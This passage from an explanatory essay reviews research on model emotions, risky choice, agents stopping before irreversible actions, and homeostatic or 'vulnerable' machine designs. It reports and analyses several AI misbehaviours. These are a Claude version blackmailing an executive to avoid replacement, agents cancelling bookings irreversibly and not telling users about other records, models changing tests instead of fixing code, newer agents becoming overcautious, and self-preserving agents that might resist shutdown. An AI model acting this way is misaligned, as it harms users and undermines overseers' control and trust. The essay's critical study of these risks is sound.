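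This is good evidence that the vectors make a difference, but it leaves open whether the emotion belongs to the model. Public statements have sometimes gone further than the paper. Williams quotes Chris Olah, one of its authors, as saying that his team finds "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

Williams would look for evidence in what a model tries to continue or stop. Ren and colleagues let models end a conversation by calling a software function. The models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. The models might have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the ratings and the exits. Williams also notes that none of the three main studies tested whether a model would act to change its own internal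 state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* proposes another kind of evidence, a structure that follows the system's own history and that human emotion concepts cannot fully explain. The maze experiment partly fits this description, because the model's own rewards gave the emoji their significance. Glover's method could fit it better if the software stored echoes of a system's own successes and failures instead of passages an experimenter gave it to read.

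## How language models choose when their choices have outcomes

Researchers can also study a model from its behaviour alone, by watching how it chooses when each choice brings a result. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three psychological games to 360 people, 120 per game, and to five language models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have superseded all five.

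### The Iowa game with a written record

The first game was a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. Li and colleagues replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs to make it harder for a model to rely on training data about the original. The game lasted 80 rounds, and all five models did better than people. In the last ten rounds, people chose one of the good options 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models at least 95%.

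To compare how the players learned, the researchers fitted a formula to their choices. Each time a player chooses a deck, its value changes:

new value = A × old value + reaction to the latest result

The number A is the fraction of a past result's weight that remains after each round. If A is 0.9, a result still has about 35% of its original weight ten rounds later, and if A is 0.5, it has about 0.1%. A second number, λ (lambda), sets how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size. All five models had a higher A than people did, and all except GPT-4o had a higher λ.

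This result is hard to interpret, mainly because the models had a complete record. Before every choice, the prompt listed each earlier choice with its reward and penalty. The people saw each result and a running total but had to remember earlier results, so the models would naturally seem to forget less. The models also wrote out their reasons before choosing, so the game could not reveal a stage at which they chose well without being able to explain why, which the Iowa researchers had looked for in people.

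A player can do well at this game without anything like a hunch. Li and colleagues also ran two standard statistical strategies. One is a short program that averages each deck's results, usually picks the deck with the best average so far, and occasionally tries another at random. Four of the models came close to the scores of these strategies.

The test would be harder without the list. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) includes prompts for a version of the game in which each message reports only the latest result and the total, and for versions with the full list or with notes the model writes for itself. Even without the list, anything a model learned during the game would have to be in its context window, so it would still be using a record.

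### Betting when the odds are known

In the second game, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. The player picks a colour and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on it. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, while people did so less reliably when the split was six to four. But people adjusted their bets to the odds, betting about a quarter of their points at six to four and much more at nine to one. The models adjusted far less. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini typically bet less than 30%.

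The two boldest models also had the highest scores. Li and colleagues count a 95% bet in every round as the best strategy, because it gives the highest average. At six to four, someone who bets a fraction *b* of their points multiplies them on average by

0.6 × (1 + *b*) + 0.4 × (1 − *b*) = 1 + 0.2*b*

which is larger for larger bets. However, the average conceals how often bold players are ruined. Suppose a player starts with 100 points and bets five times at these odds, winning three times and losing twice:

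betting 95%: 100 × 1.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 2 points

betting 25%: 100 × 1.25³ × 0.75² ≈ 110 points

Betting 95% has the higher average only because about 8% of players win all five bets and finish with around 2,800 points.

In the experiment, players got a fresh 100 points every eight rounds, so losing nearly everything did not matter for long. People who bet their savings cannot expect a reset. Having something to lose ought to change their decision, and the human pattern of betting less when the odds are poor is wiser for them. Li and colleagues mention that people with addiction or depression often fail to adjust their bets, but a model may do the same simply because it is maximising its average winnings, which is more or less what the instructions asked.

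In the third game, players matched cards by colour, shape or number, according to a hidden rule that changed without warning. Four models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. Those four models' mistakes came mostly from following the old rule after it had changed, whereas people's mistakes were mostly random. The prompt again helped the models by including their own reasoning from earlier rounds.

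### Stated odds and lists of results

Newer models differ from one another more than these results suggest. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices in two forms. One form stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and the other listed 20 or 100 payoffs from each option. This comparison resembles the human experiments on described and sampled outcomes, except that the people and models read the payoffs instead of drawing them one by one.

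Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly took the option with the higher average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always takes that option. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. The figure for people is probably so low because the researchers chose problems on which people tend not to take the option with the higher average payoff.

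The highest correlation between any leading model and people was 0.42, so conversational models were not simply more humanlike. They often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options or presented a gain as a loss, which people did much less.

Replacing the odds with a list of payoffs made little difference to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. It made the conversational models much worse at choosing the option with the higher average payoff, and it affected most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models too. People came closer to choosing that option when they had the list. Even 100 payoffs fill only a small part of the context window, and many models did better with 100 than with 20, so a lack of space does not explain the models' difficulty.

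Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning explains most of the difference between the two groups. The ordinary version of a small Qwen model behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The researchers also compared versions saved at different stages of training and found no consistent effect of the later stages, including reinforcement learning. They suspect that the groups separate earlier, when developers train a model on example answers. If so, the models that chose better learned from worked solutions rather than from gains and losses of their own.

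### Learning from one result after another

Neither form of the choice in that experiment let a model act and see what happened. In Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people each chose between two options 100 times. After every choice, they saw what both options had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid nothing. The risky one paid 1 point nine times in ten and cost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of

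0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

People took the risky option 71% of the time, and the models took it between 74% and 90% of the time. Both acted as if the rare loss mattered less than it should.

The models' and people's averages are similar, but their choices differed from round to round. The rule of choosing whichever option did better in the last round matched between 78% and 91% of the models' choices across four tasks and 67% of people's. After a loss of 10 points, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. People were most willing to take the risky option three rounds after a loss, then gradually became warier, as if another loss were due. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns, although this task had none.

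Some of the models received the full list of results before every choice, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, but still relied mainly on the latest one. This may be partly because they were small, inexpensive models. They also had to answer with a single letter, whereas the models in the earlier experiment wrote out their reasons first. Answering immediately, with no room to add up the results, is the closest these experiments come to making a model choose by feel. The models that did so overreacted to the last result and neglected the rest, while Darlene's quick judgement drew on six years of patients.

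### Do models dislike losses more than they like gains?

Several later experiments disagree with Li and colleagues' finding that most models react more strongly to losses than people do. The number λ has a simple meaning for an even chance of winning an amount *G* or losing an amount *L*. A person accepts the gamble if

*G* > λ × *L*

At λ = 1, gains and losses count equally. At λ = 2, a person would need a possible win of £20 to risk losing £10.

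Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with stated odds. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, asked two models whether they would accept a coin toss that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $10. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes similar gambles with small Qwen3 models.

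| Experiment | What the model saw | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The result of each round in the Iowa game | Higher than people's in four of five models |
| Marks and Vollberg | Amounts and odds | 0.88 to 1.59, depending on the model |
| Yechiam and Tarabeih | Amounts and odds | 1.09 for GPT-4o |
| Yechiam and Tarabeih | The same, after a summary of research on loss aversion | Up to 1.79 for GPT-4o |
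| *Sparks of Rationality* | Amounts and odds | About 1 for Qwen3 models that reason first |

The Iowa game is a poor way to measure λ. Its bad decks carry the largest losses, so both people who dread losses and people who have worked out the averages will avoid them. λ also has to be estimated from the same choices as the player's memory for earlier results and consistency in choosing. Ge and colleagues had a similar problem. When every outcome is a loss, their formula cannot separate strong loss aversion from decisive choosing, and several models were fitted with a λ of 1,000, the highest value allowed.

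The experiments also compare models with different human benchmarks. Li and colleagues used their own participants, while Marks and Vollberg used published estimates of about 2. Yechiam and Tarabeih draw on three reviews of human experiments, with averages of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's 1.09 is far below the first average and about the same as the last. Yechiam co-wrote the review with the lowest average, which covers a narrower set of gambles.

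Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. After GPT-4o read the summary of the review that found strong loss aversion, its λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79, even though the review treats loss aversion as a bias. After the summary of the review that found almost none, its λ was 1.04. In another experiment, GPT-4o and a Qwen model imitated a supposed group of 43 people about as closely as a group of 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this shallow copying. However, the prompt in the review experiment told the models to use only the information provided, which may have led them to answer as the people in the research did.

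Inducing an emotion can also change a model's choices. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that one way of inducing fear in the Qwen3 models generally made them more sensitive to losses, while another often made them reject nearly every gamble. This agrees with the steering experiments on Claude, in which an emotion vector could change a choice without improving it.

Models may also rate losses in a way that doesn't match their choices. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how each gain or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When models rated one outcome at a time, eight of nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the greater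 intensity of gains disappeared or reversed. The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did, so they provide little evidence that a feeling-like signal influenced the decisions.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini play the part of survey respondents in four cities. Both models were more cautious than the real respondents, but none of the gambles could lose money, so this was not evidence of loss aversion. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes six models playing a slot machine. The models wrote more about winning back their losses when the prompt gave them a goal, and five of the six also wrote more about it when they could vary their bets. In some responses, the model made winning the money back its new aim and raised its bet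 sharply. A single number for loss aversion could not describe a player that takes larger risks to undo its losses.

### Threats, tips and stated pain

Even if a few sentences can change how a model treats losses, describing a stake to it may not improve its answers. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats and offers of a tip on difficult academic questions and found that neither had a meaningful effect overall. Results on some individual questions improved by up to 36%, but there was no reliable way to predict which ones, and a few large swings are likely when researchers try several prompts on many questions. The overall result does not support a 2025 remark by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, reported by Search Engine Journal, that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

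A threat adds no knowledge, so it could help with such questions only if the model had been answering less well than it could. Threats and promised tips are also stakes in words only, because the model ends up the same whether or not the user follows through.

In an earlier, less crude experiment, Keeling, Street and colleagues (*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, 2024) had models play for points, with a penalty of pain or a reward of pleasure attached to some choices. The pain and pleasure existed only in the description. The researchers varied the stated intensity to see whether a model would, at some level, give up points to avoid pain or gain pleasure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each did so in at least one version of the game, switching in most responses once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro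 and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, but tended to choose points over pleasure.

These models are now old, and the result has a simpler possible explanation. People often write about putting up with mild discomfort for a reward and refusing severe pain, so a model could reproduce the threshold without having anything at stake. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copy reported human preferences, which makes this explanation more plausible. Marks and Vollberg tested whether newer models' ratings of feeling account for their choices, and for the most part they did not.

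### Stopping before an action that cannot be undone

In all these games, the only penalty for a bad choice is lost points. An agent with access to a user's files or bookings can cause real losses, but the user bears them, not the agent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent's mistake may be permanent and may limit what anyone can do afterwards.

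In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, so the agent should go ahead with one but refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half. Some agents recognised the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before checking for a suitable seat, found none, and told the user that the rebooking had failed. Models that were better at tasks in general were not much better at knowing when to stop.

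More recent models do considerably better in some situations. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 16 tasks. In a typical task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations in that name and the agent cannot reverse a cancellation. The researchers varied how much the search tool showed.

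| What the search returned | Earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The count of two was enough for the earlier agents to know that something was wrong, and most could report the count when asked separately. They still cancelled the reservation in front of them more than half the time. This resembles the patients who could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, though the cause may be different. The newest models always opened the second record and then cancelled neither reservation.

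More reasoning can produce the same caution even when the model has nothing more to lose. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from low to high, it opened the second record in more than 90% of runs, up from less than 10%. At the high setting, it went ahead in less than 5% of cases with two records, but still in nearly all cases with one.

Adding a line to the prompt that told agents to do only what the user's words authorised also helped. With it, the earlier agents went ahead in 9% of cases where the count was two, down from 54%, but they hesitated more when there was only one record. The newest models were similarly overcautious when they saw a note that other records might match, and rarely acted even if no others did. Such caution protects the user but leads to some unnecessary questions.

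If a search returns exactly the same information whether there is one record or two, an agent cannot tell the two cases apart, however careful it is. Zhao and colleagues prove that it must then go ahead without asking a question equally often in both cases. It can ask every time or take the risk every time. An agent that would suffer for a mistake might choose to ask, but it would be no better at recognising the dangerous case.

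Only one of the experiments changed whether the action was reversible. In it, 13 of the earlier agents got a tool for restoring whatever they had cancelled or deleted. Agents that had previously held back now went ahead more often, so being able to undo the action did influence them. But 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead after seeing a count of two told the user about the other record in at most half of those cases. The user might therefore not learn in time that there was something to undo.

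*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents often undo correct work when they are falsely told they made a mistake. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the researchers added a check outside the model that blocked deletions and reversals until the agent pointed to evidence in the files or the user confirmed a second time. Unnecessary corrections fell by about 72%, although the agents still often accepted blame for mistakes they had not made. The check works whether or not the model has anything like Darlene's unease, but it covers only the kinds of action its designers thought to include.

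## Machines built with needs they can fail to meet

An AI agent that cancels the wrong flight strands the passenger but loses nothing itself. Some researchers want to build machines whose own condition depends on what they decide. They take the idea from homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its temperature, energy and other internal conditions within the range it needs to survive.

### Reward as the easing of a need

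In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate it from the state of the body instead. Each bodily variable has a set point, its ideal level, and the drive measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

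reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10, the drive is the square of the distance from it, and a meal adds 2 units.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth a lot to a hungry animal and nothing to one that is nearly full. An ordinary method such as temporal-difference learning can learn from rewards that vary in this way.

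Needs also compete. Keramati and Gutkin combine them so that a large need makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one. In one version of their formula,

drive = √(hunger⁴ + thirst⁴)

where hunger and thirst are the distances from the two set points. Without thirst, the meal at level 4 still brings a reward of 20. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the meal brings only about 11.5.

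The formula makes a hungry animal cautious as well. At level 4, a certain meal of 2 units brings 20. A coin toss between nothing and a meal of 4 units provides just as much food on average, but its average reward is only

½ × 0 + ½ × 32 = 16

A learner with this kind of drive would have a reason to bet more cautiously than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did on the coloured boxes. But the caution comes from the shape of the formula, so a designer could make a betting program cautious without giving it any needs, by rewarding it with the logarithm of its points.

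The theory also explains why animals should value early rewards more than late ones. An animal that eats its way from level 4 to level 10 earns 20 + 12 + 4 = 36. Another that first starves down to level 2 earns −28 + 28 + 20 + 12 + 4, which is also 36, although it comes closer to death. If each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the first animal's total is about 34 and the second's is about 25. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with this kind of discounting, collecting the most reward and staying closest to the set point are the same goal.

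A learner with such a drive can act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a warning cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. Over that time, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with the same kind of reward also learned to do this.

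A machine built with needs can also learn to avoid disaster without going through one. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down at each step. Every step away from the set point brought a small punishment, which made the next step in that direction less likely. In 1,500 steps, no agent got further than 61 units from the set point. If animals learn in a similar way, many small consequences can teach them lessons that people usually credit to a few terrible ones.

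However, a bodily need does not guarantee that the reward is accurate. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water piped into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will meet the need, since digestion takes too long. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. It raises the estimate without meeting the need, much as a model earns a reward by changing the tests instead of fixing the program.

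Later researchers have extended the theory. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt. The salt study does not settle how to observe the drive itself in a brain.

### A body that can be damaged

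*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes building machines on the same principle that Keramati and Gutkin used to explain animals. Man and Damasio want a machine to have its own goal of staying in working order, unlike a chess program, whose designers gave it the goal of winning.

An ordinary robot has little need for such a goal, because people charge and repair it and scratches don't harm its metal shell. Engineers usually make a robot more resilient by adding armour or computing power, but in a passage quoted in *Mind the matter*, Man and Damasio propose to begin "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". They would make the robot's body from soft materials with embedded sensors. If something cut its skin, the robot would detect the damage, connect it with what it had seen and heard, and learn to protect itself.

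Man and Damasio describe feelings in living things as the mental expression of how well the body is doing. They think a machine that monitored its own condition in this way could have an equivalent of feeling, and would cope better with situations its designers did not foresee. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes them as expecting that such a robot's "basic goals and values would be organically discovered".

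### Digits that change the network reading them

Three years later, Man, Damasio and Neven tested part of the proposal in software in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and treated its learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the weights, as its bodily condition. The digits 0 to 4 lower the learning rate and 5 to 9 raise it. They compare the network to someone who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer and needs an occasional drink to stay at the right level of alertness.

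At regular intervals, for example after every 100 images, the network can accept or refuse the change that the current digit would make to its learning rate. The software trains one trial version of the network at the present rate and another at the changed rate, and accepts the change if the second version recognises more of the most recent images correctly.

The researchers also repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that every picture of a 0 might become a "nine" and every picture of a 9 a "zero". Each swap also reversed the effect of each picture on the learning rate. For comparison, they trained a network with a fixed learning rate and another whose rate varied at random, and ran each kind 20 times.

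When the labels never changed, the fixed network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was slightly worse, and stayed so up to about ten swaps in each pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. Man and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

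The benefit was greatest when the labels changed fastest because a low learning rate makes a network slow to forget. A simple running average shows the effect. With a learning rate of 0.005, which is where the networks started, the average keeps

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

of its old value after 100 new examples. With a rate of 0.05 it keeps less than 1%. Slow forgetting is useful when labels are stable, because it averages out the peculiarities of single examples. If a swap comes every 100 images, it leaves the network full of labels that are no longer true. The homeostatic network raised its learning rate under these conditions, and the fixed network could not.

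When calm and stormy periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its rate quickly in the storms but hardly lowered it afterwards, so its accuracy in later calm periods was relatively poor.

The experiment shows that a network does better in a changing world if it can adjust its learning rate, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has to need something. A program could try a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate every 100 images and keep whichever worked best, without any digits that act as coffee or beer. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with such a program, or with Adam, a widely used method that automatically adjusts the size of each weight's changes. They doubt that such methods suit a world where old examples mislead.

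The danger to the network was also smaller than the description suggests. Man and colleagues write that a misread digit can lead the network to expect the wrong effect on itself. But in their published pseudocode, the effect depends on how the network classifies the digit. If it classifies a 2 as a 7 and accepts the proposed increase in its learning rate, the rate goes up. A person who mistakes beer for coffee does not become more alert by drinking it. The network can still harm itself by choosing a bad rate, but at least in this version of the procedure, misreading a digit never makes the effect differ from the one expected.

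Man and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of images were simple and that the network was never given a kind of picture it had not seen before. This early result concerns one adjustable number in a small network, and it isn't enough to support the general claim that vulnerability makes machines more intelligent.

### From vulnerability to care

Damasio also co-wrote *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly that vulnerability would make machines both more adaptable and more caring. The paper starts from two facts about living things. An animal is part of the world it acts on, so events can change its senses, its limbs and the way it makes decisions. It also has to keep working to stop itself drifting towards states from which it cannot recover, the last of which is death.

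To survive for long in a world like this, an agent has to preserve its influence over what happens next, which researchers call empowerment and which it loses entirely if it dies. To preserve that influence when circumstances change, the agent has to understand what causes what, because habits suited to a single task will stop working. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this understanding to transfer to new situations, which is why they think such agents would generalise.

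Christov-Moore and colleagues start their case for care from the fact that other agents can widen or narrow one's options. An agent whose future depends on others therefore has a reason to keep them able to act. The researchers add that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary around itself, because it controls even its own body imperfectly. It may therefore come to treat reliable partners as part of what it has to look after.

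The weak point in this argument is that it relies on the machine needing people. A machine that stopped needing them would lose this reason to look after them, much as a farmer who looks after a tractor because he needs it may scrap it when a better one arrives. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that domination usually backfires in an open-ended, interdependent world, but that is a prediction about which strategies will succeed.

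The experiments they cite also suggest that care for others has to be built in. In one, two simulated agents each had to maintain their internal state to survive. Even agents that could see their partner's need helped only when the researchers made that need part of the helper's own drive. In the earlier example, an agent at energy level 8 earns a reward of 4 by eating a 2-unit meal and nothing by giving it to a partner at level 4. If the agent's drive also includes the partner's, giving the meal away earns 20.

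Other follow-up studies support the claim about adaptability better. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that agents that used the state of their own bodies to switch between strategies did better than standard designs, and that their advantage grew as the environment became more complex. In another study, agents built to keep their future actions as varied as possible explored freely when they had plenty of energy and went straight to food when their energy ran low, although they received no reward for surviving. These are simulations, and none involves a language model.

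Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect mortal agents to be wary of actions they can't undo. Smashing a glass jar, for example, is harder to reverse than taking off its lid. Such wariness would be valuable in agents like those that cancelled the wrong reservation. But a mortal agent would learn to fear what was irreversible for itself. The cancelled reservation is irreversible for the passenger, so the agent would still have to learn to count the passenger's loss as its own.

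### What the moving dots show

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, apply similar ideas to models that process images and video as well as text. Damasio is again a co-author, and *Neuron* published the paper in April 2026. The paper distinguishes external embodiment (acting in the physical world) from internal embodiment (continuously tracking one's own internal state, as a person does with hunger or tiredness). Robotics gives a model some external embodiment, but Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody has yet given these models internal embodiment in the biological sense.

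Kadambi and colleagues' best-known illustration is a point-light display, about a dozen dots placed on the joints of an invisible person. People recognise the figure at once. A version of Google's Gemini 2.0 labelled it a constellation. Later versions identified the body, but all three models the researchers then tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made errors when the picture was turned by 20 degrees.

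Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, ran a larger test with moving dots. The clips showed 158 solo actions, such as walking or mopping a floor, and 70 interactions between two people. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, chose between three descriptions of each clip, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models averaged 38% on the solo actions and 35% on the interactions. Two human participants got more than 90% right.

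The models clearly did badly, but the test provides little evidence of why. Each model received eight small consecutive frames from the middle of a clip, which show little of the movement. The researchers suggest technical causes, such as losing information between frames and having difficulty tracking separate dots. Newer models have replaced all six.

The test does not measure internal states either. Knowing that one is hungry or tired would not obviously help anyone see a walker in a cluster of dots. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, yet it also reports that newborns can recognise these displays. Newborns have never walked, so their ability suggests that at least part of the skill is inborn and that a system could have it without much lived experience.

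Kadambi and colleagues propose better tests of internal embodiment. In one, an agent would have a fluctuating energy level or temperature, and would sometimes have to rest or look for food when its task required something else. A fair version would compare two copies of the same model, only one with the internal signal, on tasks where both received the same information.

Their argument about safety does not depend on the dots. Kadambi says in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) that current AI systems "have no built-in costs or disincentives". Her co-author Marco Iacoboni told UCLA Health that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. It may still avoid them for other reasons. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested held back when they knew that two reservations matched, although they had nothing to lose.

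In *intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that an agent connected to a purely digital environment could have all four without a body. The conclusion depends heavily on this definition, and their main example is a thought experiment, but the argument shows that an agent might learn from consequences without having a body to protect.

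### Whether a variable can be a need

A robot vacuum cleaner monitors an internal variable, its battery level, and drives back to its charger when the level runs low, but hardly anyone would say that it cares about its battery. A programmer can label any number "energy" and reward a program for keeping it near 10, but the label does not make the number a need.

Man and colleagues themselves raise this objection to earlier systems, which kept some arbitrary value within a range. They instead choose a variable that affects how well the system works. A network that sets its learning rate badly becomes worse at recognising digits, and so worse at choosing how to adjust that rate. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest other links of this kind, such as making a robot's camera less precise as the robot's energy falls.

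This answers part of the objection. A signal that warns of a real loss of ability serves some of the same function as hunger, even though a programmer linked the signal to the loss. Evolution made that link in us, and we don't think hunger is less real because of it. But an operator can usually restore a damaged program from a saved copy, and animals have no such backup. *Mind the matter* argues for fragile physical materials instead of simulated needs. Fragile materials would make damage harder to undo, but a robot with a replaceable body and a backup of its weights would still lose only what it had learned since the last save. Whether anything matters *to* such a machine is a separate philosophical question.

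### A machine that protects itself

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that self-preserving agents might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also suggest that a vulnerable machine might accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They offer no experimental evidence for either claim.

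Man and Damasio's proposed answer, according to Science News, is to give robots two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy, with an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and other people's. The study of the two simulated agents shows that such a link can produce helping. But the link also makes how safe the robot is for people depend on how well it measures what they feel. A robot whose own drive eased whenever people looked less distressed might learn to make them hide their distress.

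The danger of self-protection arises when a system can predict that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. This can happen even in a system built without needs. The early version of Claude that blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement had no body and no energy level. The digit network had a need, but it had no way to represent being switched off, so it could not have tried to prevent it. Giving a machine survival as its main goal makes the problem worse. A narrower need, such as keeping its motors cool, would give it less to protect.

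### A machine that can be harmed

The more real a machine's needs become, the more seriously we have to consider whether we would be harming it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research towards artificial consciousness. According to *Artificial consciousness*, his reason is that a conscious machine might be able to suffer.

The objection applies especially to Man and Damasio, because they hope to build machines with an equivalent of feeling. Their method requires exposing a fragile robot to damage, which could hurt the robot if they succeed. With software, many more agents could be hurt. Keramati and Gutkin's 100,000 agents were far too simple for anyone to worry about, but a researcher could copy a more sophisticated agent just as easily.

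One reply is that a system can have the function without the feeling. *Probing for consciousness in machines* describes learning agents with internal states modelled on Damasio's theory, and calls the results functional analogues of conscious processes, not consciousness. That description is reasonable for simple agents, but it would be less reassuring for a machine designed to feel. Metzinger and others have discussed whether a system could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in something like the meditative states of the Buddhist tradition. Nobody knows how to build such a system or check whether the attempt had succeeded.

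A more practical reply is to build less than Man and Damasio propose. UCLA Health reports that the internal signals Kadambi and colleagues propose need not copy human biology, and could track uncertainty, confidence and processing load, for example. An agent could use a lasting signal of uncertainty to stop before it cancelled a passenger's flight, even if the signal didn't represent any harm to the agent. This design gives up the idea that the machine has something of its own at stake, but stopping would still protect the passenger.

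## Whether deployed AI systems accumulate the consequences of what they do

An agent's mistake, such as cancelling the wrong flight, can improve later decisions only if a record of it reaches whichever system makes them. A language model has no single memory for such records, but developers can store them in four places.

| Place | What it holds | What brings it back | How long it lasts | What gets lost |
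|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the episode | Nothing further, because the model already has the text in front of it | Until the conversation ends or software cuts the text to make room | Everything, unless something saves it |
| External notes | A summary or lesson in words | A search, or software that adds the note to the context window | Until somebody deletes or rewrites it | Whatever the writer left out |
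| Updated weights | Small changes to a great many numbers | Any sufficiently similar situation | Until later training overwrites it | The details of the episode, and sometimes older knowledge |
| The next model's training data | A saved conversation, incident report or news story | Training, and then any sufficiently similar situation | As long as developers keep using the data | Any benefit to the model that made the mistake |

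A note such as "check for a second reservation in the same name" can last for years and still have no effect if the search doesn't find it. Glover's stored echoes are experimental notes that contain part of the model's internal activity as well as words.

Once training has updated a model's weights, past mistakes can affect its behaviour without the model having to look them up. After reward training on many mistaken flight cancellations, a model might hesitate over every cancellation without being able to name a flight that went wrong. If a later model instead reads about one of these mistakes in an incident report, it learns of the outcome only from a description, even though its predecessor made the mistake.

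### Why new training can erase old knowledge

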